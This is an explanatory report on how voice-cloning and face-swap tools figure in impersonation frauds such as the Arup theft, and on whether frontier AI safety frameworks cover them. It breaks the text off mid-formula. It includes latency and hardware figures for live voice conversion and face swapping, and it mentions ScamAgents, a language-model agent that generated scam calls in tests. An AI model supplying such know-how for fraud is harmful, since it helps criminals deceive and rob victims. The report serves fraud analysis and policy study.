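# Voice-cloning and deepfake tools in impersonation fraud, and the scope of frontier AI safety frameworks

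## The parts of an impersonation fraud and the idea of a frontier safety framework

Impersonation fraud is theft in which the victim pays because they believe they are dealing with a particular person or office, such as their chief executive, a grandchild or the tax authority. The crime is far older than AI, but in recent years criminals have gained software for voice cloning and face swapping. Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. A face swap replaces the face in a recorded or live video with someone else's while keeping the movements. Both produce deepfakes, which are audio, images or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions executives who authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people who sent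 smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one.

Over roughly the same years, the leading AI developers began to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and some legislators have since written similar duties into law. These frontier frameworks deal mostly with dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Suppose a payments clerk gets an email that appears to come from her director, followed by a call in what sounds like the director's voice, and sends the money. A fraud like this has several parts, and different tools can do them, so which AI system was used and whether any frontier framework covers it depend on which part one means.

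### Six parts of the fraud

Researchers divide the crime in different ways. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses six stages, including evading detection and scaling up to more victims. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026), a practitioner's preprint, uses eight, several of which concern the victim's state of mind. Dividing the fraud by task makes it simpler to identify what each tool was used for.

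| Task | Specialised voice or face generator | Language model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | No | Yes, with web search | Yes |
| Writing the messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Producing the voice or face | Yes | Only if it also outputs speech or video | Seldom, if the victim knows the person well |
| Holding a live conversation | Supplies the sound and picture | Supplies the words | Yes, a human caller |
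| Reaching the victim through a trusted channel | No | Helps at the margin | Yes |
| Moving the money | No | Helps at the margin | Yes |

A language model fits most naturally into the research and writing stages of the fraud. It can sort public information about a company, translate, and imitate the style of a particular manager's emails. Criminals could already do all of this with search engines and some patience, so the model mainly saves time and makes the writing more fluent. The criminal also has to find recordings of the person whose voice or face they want to copy, which a language model cannot write. A speech posted online is often enough. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that an attacker needs less than 30 seconds of audio.

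The copy is the one part of the fraud for which a specialised generator is hard to replace. A gifted mimic might manage it, but few gangs have one for every target. Cloning matters when the victim knows the person being impersonated, but a caller who claims to be from the police or the bank's security team can use any voice, since the victim has never heard the real one.

Live conversation requires choosing the words and making them sound right. A human fraudster can do the talking while a generator converts his voice into the director's. Alternatively, a language model can choose the words and a generator can speak them, which is called a voice agent. Many phone frauds need neither a generator nor a language model. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam detection, presented participants with a five-stage call drawn from real voice-phishing cases. The call had 40 utterances, which is short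 enough for a person to work from a printed script. *ScamAgents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that planned and generated scam calls turn by turn in five scenarios, including a fake insurance check and a fake lottery win. Because the agent talked to a simulated user, the work is evidence that a model can keep such a conversation going, but it provides little evidence about whether a real person would pay.

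To reach the victim through a channel they trust, a fraudster needs something like a hijacked mailbox, a false caller number or a plausible meeting invitation. Ashraf describes a typical sequence in which an email sets the context, a video conference shows familiar faces, and an encrypted messaging app carries the payment instructions outside the company's records. A good voice clone doesn't give the fraudster access to any of these channels, but it does benefit from them, because a phone or internet call bypasses companies' email filters.

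Somebody also has to control accounts, move the money across borders and turn it into cash or cryptocurrency before the bank reacts. The best testimony on this comes from romance baiting, a related crime in which syndicates groom victims by text for weeks before asking for large sums. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with insiders of these syndicates, who said that senior specialists take over for the final extraction and that the syndicates consider laundering too critical to automate. The parallel with impersonation fraud seems close for the laundering but is loose for the conversation itself, because grooming a stranger for weeks differs from posing as someone's boss for an hour.

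### Two families of model

A specialised generator is a model or service built to produce speech, faces or video rather than to perform many different tasks. These tools are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs. A voice generator takes a recording of the target and either a text to read or another person's speech to convert, and returns audio in the target's voice. A face-swap tool takes pictures of the target and a video of someone else, and returns the same video with the target's face. Neither tool can compose a reply to a suspicious clerk.

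A language model is trained to produce text in response to text. In a fraud, the output might be an email, a translation, a call script or the next reply in a chat.

The law mostly uses a third term, "general-purpose model", which means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. EU law attaches duties to this class. The leading language models belong to it, and several now process more than text. Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, as processing text, images and audio. A general-purpose model that also speaks could in principle serve as the voice generator, if its developer lets it copy voices.

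The boundary is also unclear because some AI that many people would call specialised can be classed as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues' table of types of general-purpose AI includes image generators such as Midjourney and video generators such as Sora and Runway, but it has no row for voice generators. Under the criterion in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, generating audio counts as generating language, just as generating text does. However, the law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission excludes a model that can only transcribe speech, even one large enough to meet the computing criterion, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model that can only generate speech in cloned voices may be too narrow as well, even though it produces audio.

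That computing criterion rests on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations each performed per second gives an estimate. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Training it took 370,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Training compute rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. Regulators find the number convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it does not measure how convincingly a model can imitate a voice, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited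 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

### How a frontier framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy, or a law modelled on such policies, that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The research organisation METR introduced the concept of such a framework in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

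Under a frontier safety framework, the developer says which models the policy covers and names its hazard categories, the kinds of danger it will test those models for. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyber offence and the automation of AI research. For each category, the developer works out how a model could lead to severe harm and sets a threshold at the level of ability where that becomes a serious possibility. It tests the model, usually before release and sometimes during training. If the results reach the threshold, the developer is supposed to apply safeguards, which may be tighter security around the weights (the files that hold the trained model), filters and monitoring on what users ask, restricted access, or a halt to release or development. Bengio and colleagues call this an if-then commitment. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create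 and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer applies enhanced security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

Actual policies are less uniform than this. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that the published thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed one.

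A frontier safety framework's thresholds apply to impersonation fraud only if the model belongs to the covered class and the harm belongs to a listed category. A small voice generator from a minor company probably falls outside the covered class. A frontier language model used to write a fraudulent email is covered, but fraud may not be a listed category. If it isn't, it may remain unlisted. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most providers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and that current frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance.

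The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier differently. It includes models at the frontier of capability in specialised domains and sets no fixed threshold for training compute. It also places misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns. Under this definition, the world's best voice generator could count as frontier AI, but the tenth best probably would not, even though it may be good enough for a fraudulent phone call.

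### Three questions about a theft

When people say that AI was behind a fraud, they may mean that the criminals used AI, that they used a particular kind of AI, or that the fraud would have failed without it. Proof of the first claim does not establish the other two, but writers on the subject often confuse them. Ashraf, for instance, cites the 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded in 2024, and calls generative AI the force-multiplier behind the surge. Those totals do not separate thefts that involved AI from thefts that did not, so they are not evidence that AI caused the rise.

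Records of thefts mainly help show whether the criminals used AI. This evidence varies in quality, so Ashraf sensibly proposes grading each case as confirmed, likely or alleged. In his one worked example, he grades the January 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong as confirmed, based on a police assessment. His coding scheme also records whether the deception came as text, audio or video, which hints at the kind of tool, but it has no field for the tool itself. This omission reflects the available evidence, since Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify which AI models the criminals used. Many victims also keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the recorded cases are unlikely to be a fair sample.

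Technical measurement can narrow down which kind of AI would have been enough for a fraud. If a small generator can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio on an ordinary computer, then voice cloning didn't require a frontier model, though a given gang may still have used one.

Advertisements on criminal markets show which tools criminals buy, and AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. These reports mostly cover misuse of the company's own product. The developer of a language model, for example, sees the scripts that people write with it but never hears the call. Fraud statistics measure the losses but usually don't record which tools the criminals used.

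Whether a fraud would have failed without AI is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. Experiments that include a comparison come closest. Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute put a fixed series of requests to fourteen language models, covering romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, and graded the replies against what an ordinary web search would find. In 67.5% of cases the model refused or offered nothing beyond that baseline. This is decent evidence that the information in such replies adds little for most criminals. But the tests used only text and involved no victims, so they don't show what a cloned voice adds or whether anyone would have paid.

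The texts of frameworks and laws specify which systems and harms they cover, but they aren't evidence of what criminals do. The question of what would have happened without AI also comes up in these texts, in another form. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted by METR, is likewise based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Under this approach, a developer could accept that its language model wrote the email to the clerk and still judge the added risk to be close to zero, reasoning that the fraudster would have got the money anyway with a human writer and a cheap voice generator.

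## What the Arup theft and other recorded cases show about the tools used

The best-documented deepfake theft took place at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, which lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in January 2024. Police described the method to reporters about a week after they learned of the theft, Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, and the Hong Kong government gave lawmakers a written account in June. The police did not name the software used to make the fakes, either in this case or in any other theft discussed below.

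### The Arup theft

In mid-January an employee in the finance department received a message about a secret transaction, sent in the name of Arup's chief financial officer in the UK. Kong's early newspaper report, *‘Everyone looked real’*, describes it as an apparent phishing message, one whose sender poses as someone the reader trusts. The employee also had doubts, but the sender invited him to a group video meeting. He felt reassured there because the other people looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, according to a police statement reported in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*.

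All of those colleagues were fake. According to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*, the fraudsters had told the employee to expect four to six other participants. The employee introduced himself briefly and had no chance to interact after that. The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, a police inspector said this works because a fraudster who claims to be very busy and leaves at once gives the victim no chance to ask questions, and because subordinates seldom interrupt a boss.

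The fraudsters sent further payment orders by instant message. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and he discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office. When Arup came forward in May, it told the South China Morning Post that none of its internal systems were compromised (*UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*). It also told Prakash that "fake voices and images were used" (*A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, 2024).

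The police account of the meeting matters most for working out which tools the criminals needed. In an agency report that Hong Kong Free Press carried in February, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that the scammers had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to emulate their voices. He said they had recorded the videos in advance, with no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a Legislative Council member, repeated this in June. According to the reply, police believed that the criminals had generated the meeting from downloaded public clips, and since it was a recording there was "actually no interaction" between the employee and the fraudster. China Daily (2024) gave the same account that August.

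Playing a recording is much easier than faking a live meeting. The criminals could take as long as they liked over each clip and throw away the bad ones, and nobody had to answer an unexpected question in the finance chief's voice. They needed a generator for the faces and voices, but a person could write the short monologue about as easily as a language model could. A language model may still have drafted the first message or polished the payment orders, but police did not say whether one did.

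Both reports in The Standard mention that the fake finance chief also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Neither explains how the criminals made those video calls, and the government left them out of its June reply. The calls may have used more recordings or a live face swap, so the police finding of "no dialogue" is well supported only for the group meeting.

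The finding also became firmer over time. The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m in deepfake video call* (2024) cites a broadcaster's description of Chan as "speculating" that the fraudster used AI. Arup's confirmation largely settles that the voices and images were fake, but how the criminals made them remains a well-informed police inference.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). After the theft, he tried out of curiosity to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result particularly convincing. This was one attempt by someone who works in technology, but it suggests that one person with free tools could already make a crude live fake.

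### How later accounts changed the story

Many people know the Arup case from retellings that make the technology sound more advanced than the police described. TrustWord's *The 25 million deepfake video call*, for example, calls it a "multi-person, real-time deepfake deployment". That would have required software that could animate several faces at once without noticeable delay, plus people or models to speak for each of them, but the criminals could have carried out the fraud the police described without either.

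Other retellings get the participants wrong. Stewarts' *Multi million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses* mentions only one deepfaked participant, the finance chief. Market Realist says 15 other employees were on the call, probably confusing the number of participants with the 15 transfers. The headline of Trend Micro's *深偽 (Deepfake) 詐騙了銀行 2,500 萬美元,接下來呢?* wrongly calls the victim a bank, but the company's reasoning about the method has held up well. Trend Micro pointed out that most tools of the time needed about 30 seconds to generate a few sentences of video, so the criminals had probably prepared clips to play during the call.

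Some people also remember the victim as a bank manager, possibly because of an earlier Hong Kong case. In that case, which the consultancy GMAL dates to 2020, callers used a clone of a director's voice and a fictional lawyer to obtain US$35 million. GMAL's summary is inconsistent, first describing the target as the branch manager of a Japanese company and then as a bank manager.

The type of generator is also guesswork. PurpleSec's *Arup Deepfake* suggests generative adversarial networks or diffusion models, two broad designs that cover a large share of image and video generators. China Daily (2024) reported in March that the criminals superimposed the executives' faces on other footage and matched it to recorded voices. Altering the lips in genuine footage of the executives would also fit the official account, and police have not said which method the criminals used.

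### Other staged meetings

Fraudsters used the method again in Hong Kong within months. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a supposed UK finance chief and then spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with him. The employee sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. According to the government's June reply, police believed the suspect had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played them during the meeting.

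In a Singapore case from March 2025, fraudsters did much of their work outside the video meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), on 24 March a fraudster posing as the chief financial officer contacted a multinational's finance director on WhatsApp about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer then called him to stress confidentiality, and the fraudsters had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting with deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and on 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to an account that the fraudsters controlled. They moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong.

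The finance director became suspicious when the fraudsters then asked for another US$1.4 million, and he alerted the bank. Police in the two cities recovered the money. The police didn't say whether the Zoom meeting was live or recorded. The lawyer's call seems to have been an ordinary conversation, and since the director presumably didn't know this lawyer, the caller wouldn't have needed to imitate a particular voice.

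The most direct evidence of method comes from another Singapore case, in May 2026, because police obtained footage of the fake meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message from an account with a profile photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister. He also received a forged letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature, emailed from an address on Proton Mail, which anyone can use for free. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, attended the meeting, and then transferred at least S$4.9 million.

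The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a Zoom call whose participants appeared to the victim to include Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of private companies. They discussed the situation in the Straits of Hormuz. Police noticed that the speakers' lips did not match their speech, all the sound came from one account, and the background was distorted. They concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over existing videos of the officials and broadcast the result.

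Two years after Arup, criminals seeking millions were still playing fairly rough recordings, but they had improved the staging. The deepfaked prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, so the fraudsters must have prepared at least part of the video for this victim. A fraudster posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately after the meeting and persuaded him to pay.

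### Cloned voices on the phone

Faking a phone call doesn't require a face, but it is harder to do with a recording because the victim expects answers. The largest reported case is the theft from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026. The theft became public only that September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera and Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reported it.

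Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini knew this lawyer, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Truffa a Fideuram con un falso WhatsApp e una voce modificata*, so the voice had to sound like the lawyer's. Gli Stati Generali's *Il falso WhatsApp di Messina, la voce clonata con l'AI* adds that emails imitating the law firm supplied the account details. Molesini told his finance department to pay, and €95 million went abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

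Reuters relied on two unnamed sources for the sums and for the claim that the callers used AI to replicate the voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Gli Stati Generali reports that €59 million was recovered, which is the difference between €95 million and €36 million, but the sums it lists, €40 million from China and €13 million from Portugal, add up to €53 million. L'Unione Sarda reports "over" €40 million blocked in China and "at least" €36 million missing, so rounding may explain part of the gap.

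None of these reports describes how the voice was produced. The caller could have been a person using a voice converter, a person typing text for a generator to read, or a voice agent. Investigators seem to have made more progress in tracing the money. Milan prosecutors have one foreign suspect, whose name may be fictitious. According to L'Unione Sarda, the name is probably linked to the movement of the funds.

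A year earlier, fraudsters had approached some of Italy's richest business people in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asking for money supposedly needed to ransom journalists in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) lists three complainants: the oil businessman Massimo Moratti and the families behind the Menarini pharmaceutical group and the Beretta firearms company. Of the three, only Moratti paid. He sent about €1 million, which Reuters says he later got back. The fraudsters also contacted Giorgio Armani and the chief executive of Prada.

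ANSA wrote that the fraudsters "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice, while Reuters later stated it as fact. The case is useful because it includes people who did not pay, whom most accounts of deepfake fraud leave out. Even if the cloned voice was good, it evidently didn't persuade everyone the fraudsters approached.

A theft from a businessman in the Swiss canton of Schwyz became public in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*, which summarises a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, describes a series of phone calls over two weeks in a voice that resembled a business partner's. The victim sent several million francs to an account in Asia. The fraudsters probably produced the voice live, because it would be difficult to keep up two weeks of calls with prepared clips when the victim knows the real person. But this is an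 inference from a short second-hand account, and a person speaking through a voice converter could have made all the calls.

In the best-known early case, from 2019, fraudsters imitated the chief executive of a UK energy company's parent firm. GMAL reports that they got a senior executive at the UK company to send €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier. This was more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so if the account is right, the fraudsters cloned a voice well enough to deceive an executive without a modern chatbot. But GMAL is only repeating the story and gives no evidence that the voice came from software rather than a good mimic.

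### A romance ring in Hong Kong

In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to draw victims into cryptocurrency investments. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a reply to lawmakers that December, says a triad society controlled the syndicate, the case involved more than HK$360 million, and police arrested 27 people.

Like romance baiting, the ring's scheme only loosely fits impersonation fraud, because the victim may fall for an invented person. The face has to be consistent and attractive but needn't resemble anyone real. People often cite the ring as an example of face swaps on live video calls. The government's reply mentions deepfake technology and online dating but not live calls, so it is unclear from the official record whether the syndicate's members swapped faces live or sent prepared pictures and clips.

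### The cases by part of the fraud

The table below breaks each of these thefts into the six parts of a fraud. "Documented" means police, a government or the victim company has described on the record how the criminals did that part. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the rest of the account or rests on unnamed or second-hand sources. Everything else is marked "unknown".

| Case | Researching the target | Writing the messages | Producing the voice or face | Holding a live conversation | Reaching the victim | Moving the money |
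|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy company, 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: cloned voice | Unknown | Inferred: phone | Inferred: supposed supplier in Hungary |
| Arup, January 2024 | Documented: public footage | Unknown | Documented: recorded deepfakes | Documented: none in the group meeting | Documented: email, video meeting, instant messages | Documented: five local accounts |
| Hong Kong trading company, May 2024 | Documented: public footage | Unknown | Documented: altered public videos | Unknown | Documented: WhatsApp, video meeting | Documented: one local account |
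| Hong Kong romance ring, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: deepfakes of unstated type | Unknown | Documented: online dating | Documented: cryptocurrency investments |
| Crosetto calls, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: cloned voice | Unknown | Inferred: phone | Inferred: overseas account |
| Singapore finance director, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: deepfakes of unstated type | Inferred: human caller as lawyer | Documented: WhatsApp, phone, Zoom | Documented: local account, then Hong Kong |
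| Schwyz businessman, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: cloned voice | Inferred: calls over two weeks | Inferred: phone | Inferred: account in Asia |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | Inferred: knowledge of his contacts | Unknown | Inferred: cloned voice | Inferred: call from the "lawyer" | Inferred: WhatsApp, phone, email | Inferred: foreign accounts, then cryptocurrency |
| Singapore officials, May 2026 | Inferred: targets with government contacts | Unknown | Documented: old video with false speech | Inferred: human "lawyer" afterwards | Documented: WhatsApp, email, Zoom | Documented: corporate account |

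The column for writing is "unknown" in every row. Police often have the messages but haven't said how the criminals composed them, so a language model may have written all of them or none.

This gap isn't evidence that the criminals managed without language models, because the two kinds of tool leave different traces. A face or voice generator can leave lips out of step with the sound, or a distorted background, and the real executive can swear that he was never in the meeting. A fluent email from a language model looks like one written by a person. Investigators also have little reason to ask how the text was written, since they can trace the money and charge the suspects without knowing. Case records will therefore tend to show specialised generators more often than language models, even if criminals use both equally.

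The column for the voice or face is fuller, but its entries are no more specific than terms like "deepfake technology". The records don't show whether the criminals paid for a commercial service, downloaded free software or bought finished clips. All the documented entries are consistent with the use of specialised generators, and none would have required a general-purpose model.

Large thefts can also happen with no sign of AI. Fintech News Singapore reports that the chief executive of a Singapore firm took a WhatsApp call in April 2026 from someone posing as the chairman of the company's headquarters. Over the next few days, the firm transferred US$36.3 million for a supposed acquisition, well above the Arup loss. Its report mentions no cloned voice. The caller may have used one without anyone realising, or the chief executive may not have known the chairman's voice well enough to notice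 a difference.

Publicised cases are a selected sample, and embarrassment among victims is only one reason. Police told Kong that they publicised the Arup theft because it was the first of its kind in Hong Kong and involved a large sum, so smaller and more ordinary cases are less likely to reach the news. Hong Kong police received only three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November 2024, while a lawmaker's question in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025 cites police data showing 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025. The periods differ, and police can count a case as a deepfake only if someone recognises it as one. A grandmother who loses a few thousand dollars to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and a company that stops a fake call has little reason to announce it.

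## How voice and face generators work and how much computing they need

Police phrases such as "deepfake technology" don't specify how much equipment the criminals had. Technical papers can't establish what they used, but they show what would have been enough. Since 2025, developers have published several voice and face generators with details of their size, training data and hardware, so readers can check whether copying a person requires anything close to a frontier model.

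### Turning text into a particular voice

A voice-cloning model usually works on compressed audio. A program called a codec cuts a recording into short frames and replaces each frame with a few whole numbers, which refer to entries in tables of learned sound patterns. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that uses 15 frames a second and ten numbers per frame, each picked from 4,096 entries. Picking one of 4,096 entries takes 12 bits, so a second of speech takes 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits. A model can learn to predict this sequence of numbers much as a language model learns to predict text.

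To speak in someone's voice, the model needs the new text and a description of the speaker, which can be a short recording. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic AI models, lists three inputs for its speech model: a few seconds of the person's voice, a transcript of those seconds, and the text to speak. In effect, the model extends the recording with new words.

The description can also be a numerical summary of the voice, called a speaker embedding. A separate network, trained to tell speakers apart, turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, and two recordings of the same person produce similar lists. ZONOS3-Mini, a model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, uses a list of 192 numbers. Clark and colleagues could change the apparent age or gender of a voice by shifting its embedding in certain directions.

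The researchers tested their model with both a numerical summary of the speaker's voice and a raw recording, and used speaker-recognition software to score how closely each clone matched the speaker, with 100 as a perfect match. Clones made from the numerical summary scored 81.2, and those made from the raw recording scored 69.8. Two genuine recordings of the same person scored only 73.8 on average. Since some clones scored higher than genuine speech, the score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to whether a relative would believe the voice.

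For a voicemail or a prepared video, the fraudster can generate the speech slowly and keep the best attempt. A live call requires the model to produce each second of speech in under a second and to start promptly. ZONOS3-Mini generates frames in order, so playback can begin before the sentence is finished. Clark and colleagues report that it keeps up with real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air laptop, producing the first sound in less than 0.8 seconds on the phone and 0.45 seconds on the laptop. OmniVoice, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, instead estimates how long the new speech will be, begins with every position blank, and fills in the blanks over 32 passes (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, *OmniVoice*, 2026).

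Either way, a person has to type the text, which is slow in conversation, or a language model has to write it.

### Converting a live voice

Voice conversion avoids this problem because a human does the talking. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as changing a speaker's timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another, while keeping the words.

*Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) describes the three parts of a typical live voice converter. One extracts the content of the incoming speech in small chunks, and another extracts the target's vocal style from a reference recording. The third, a vocoder, combines the two into a sound wave. Some converters extract the content with a component borrowed from speech recognition, which only tracks what the human says.

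The delay comes from waiting for a chunk of speech to arrive and then processing it. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) collects 160 milliseconds of speech at a time. On a single core of a server processor, it takes 0.322 seconds to process each second of speech, so a chunk takes 160 × 0.322 = 51.5 milliseconds and the total delay is about 212 milliseconds. Its central conversion module has only 14 million parameters. Guo and colleagues report a total delay of 77 milliseconds for SynthVC. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports 20 milliseconds, but this excludes processing time, which is short on the server processor its developers used.

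These are developers' own measurements, and a phone or internet connection would add further delay. Still, they suggest that live conversion doesn't need a graphics chip (GPU), let alone a data centre. A fraudster using a converter that changes mainly timbre still has to imitate the target's vocabulary and speaking habits, and know enough to answer questions. The caller who kept up two weeks of conversations with the Schwyz businessman would have needed that knowledge whichever tool he used.

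### Swapping and animating faces

A face swap takes the identity from the target's picture and everything else, such as expression, head position, gaze and lighting, from a video of another person. This is difficult because a face in a video shows all of these at once, so the model has to learn to separate the features that identify a person from those that vary from moment to moment.

*From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang et al., 2026) traces how face-swapping methods changed. Early systems used one shared network to encode faces and a separate network to draw each person, so users had to retrain the system for every new pair of people. Later systems insert a numerical summary of the target's face, similar to the speaker embedding used in voice cloning, into the encoded video. InSwapper, a widely used model of this type, needs only one picture of the target. Newer systems use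 diffusion or related methods, which start from random noise and refine it into video over several steps. They can produce more consistent footage but require much more computing.

Luo and colleagues' own model, StreamingSwap, shows why identity is hard to teach. Hardly any real videos show two people making exactly the same movements, so the researchers made pairs artificially. They used InSwapper to put a different face on a real video, then trained StreamingSwap to restore the original person. An ordinary training signal measures how far the output differs from the correct video, but this error barely changed with the likeness of the face. In their test, likeness varied by more than 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the error varied by less than 0.05. The researchers therefore added a separate penalty for generating the wrong person's face. Without this penalty, likeness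 fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

They also timed several face swappers on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. They measured delay as the time for one run of the model, which may produce one frame or a batch.

| Model | Frames per second | Delay in seconds | Likeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 28.6 | 0.05 | 0.735 |
| BlendFace | 16.5 | 0.28 | 0.533 |
| StreamingSwap | 21.2 | 1.78 | 0.577 |
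| DreamID-V | 1.8 | 44.9 | 0.734 |

All four are fast enough to make a recording. A ten-minute video at 25 frames per second has 15,000 frames, which DreamID-V could process in about 2.3 hours. A live meeting is more demanding. InSwapper keeps up with ordinary video, but it treats each frame separately, which can cause flicker. StreamingSwap produces enough frames for a passable picture, but its delay of nearly two seconds would be awkward in conversation, and the fraudster would have to delay the sound to match. In tests, smaller batches cut the delay to 0.35 seconds but reduced the speed to 11 frames per second.

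A related technique animates a still photograph. The model receives the photograph and a source of movement, which may be a video of another person or a speech recording from which it predicts lip and head movements. It then generates a video of the photographed person making those movements. A face swap keeps most of the real footage, but here the model must invent whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth or the side of the head. A narrower version changes only the mouth in real footage, which would be enough for recordings like the one of Singapore's president and prime minister.

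### The size of recent open models

The developers of the models below have published detailed accounts of training, and anyone can download the two speech models.

| Model | Output | Parameters | Training data | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice (2026) | Speech | About 0.6 billion | 581,000 hours of speech | 8 H800 chips for 9.66 days |
| ZONOS3-Mini (2026) | Speech | 0.886 billion | 6.1 million hours of speech | 112 H100 chips |
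| StreamingSwap (2026) | Face swap | Not reported | 1,000 hours of video | 4 H100 chips |

ZONOS3-Mini runs on a phone partly because only about 100 million of its 886 million parameters are active at each step. That total excludes the codec, which has another 1.99 billion parameters. Zyphra made a reduced decoder with 144 million parameters for small devices.

Some speech models are smaller. *ZipVoice* (2025) describes a cloning model with about 123 million parameters, trained on 100,000 hours of speech. *CLEAR* (2025) reports training a speech model on 50,000 hours of recordings in 118 hours with six RTX 4090 graphics cards.

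A voice model trained with little computing may not clone voices well. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a model of 556 million parameters, trained on four RTX 6000 cards, that at first tended to produce a similar voice from its training set when given an unfamiliar one. Its developers attributed this to how they had paired recordings in training, not to the amount of computing. A criminal could avoid the problem by downloading a finished model that someone else had already corrected. The amount of computing used in training therefore matters mainly for rules that classify models by it.

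### One training run worked through

OmniVoice's developers report enough to estimate its training compute with this formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

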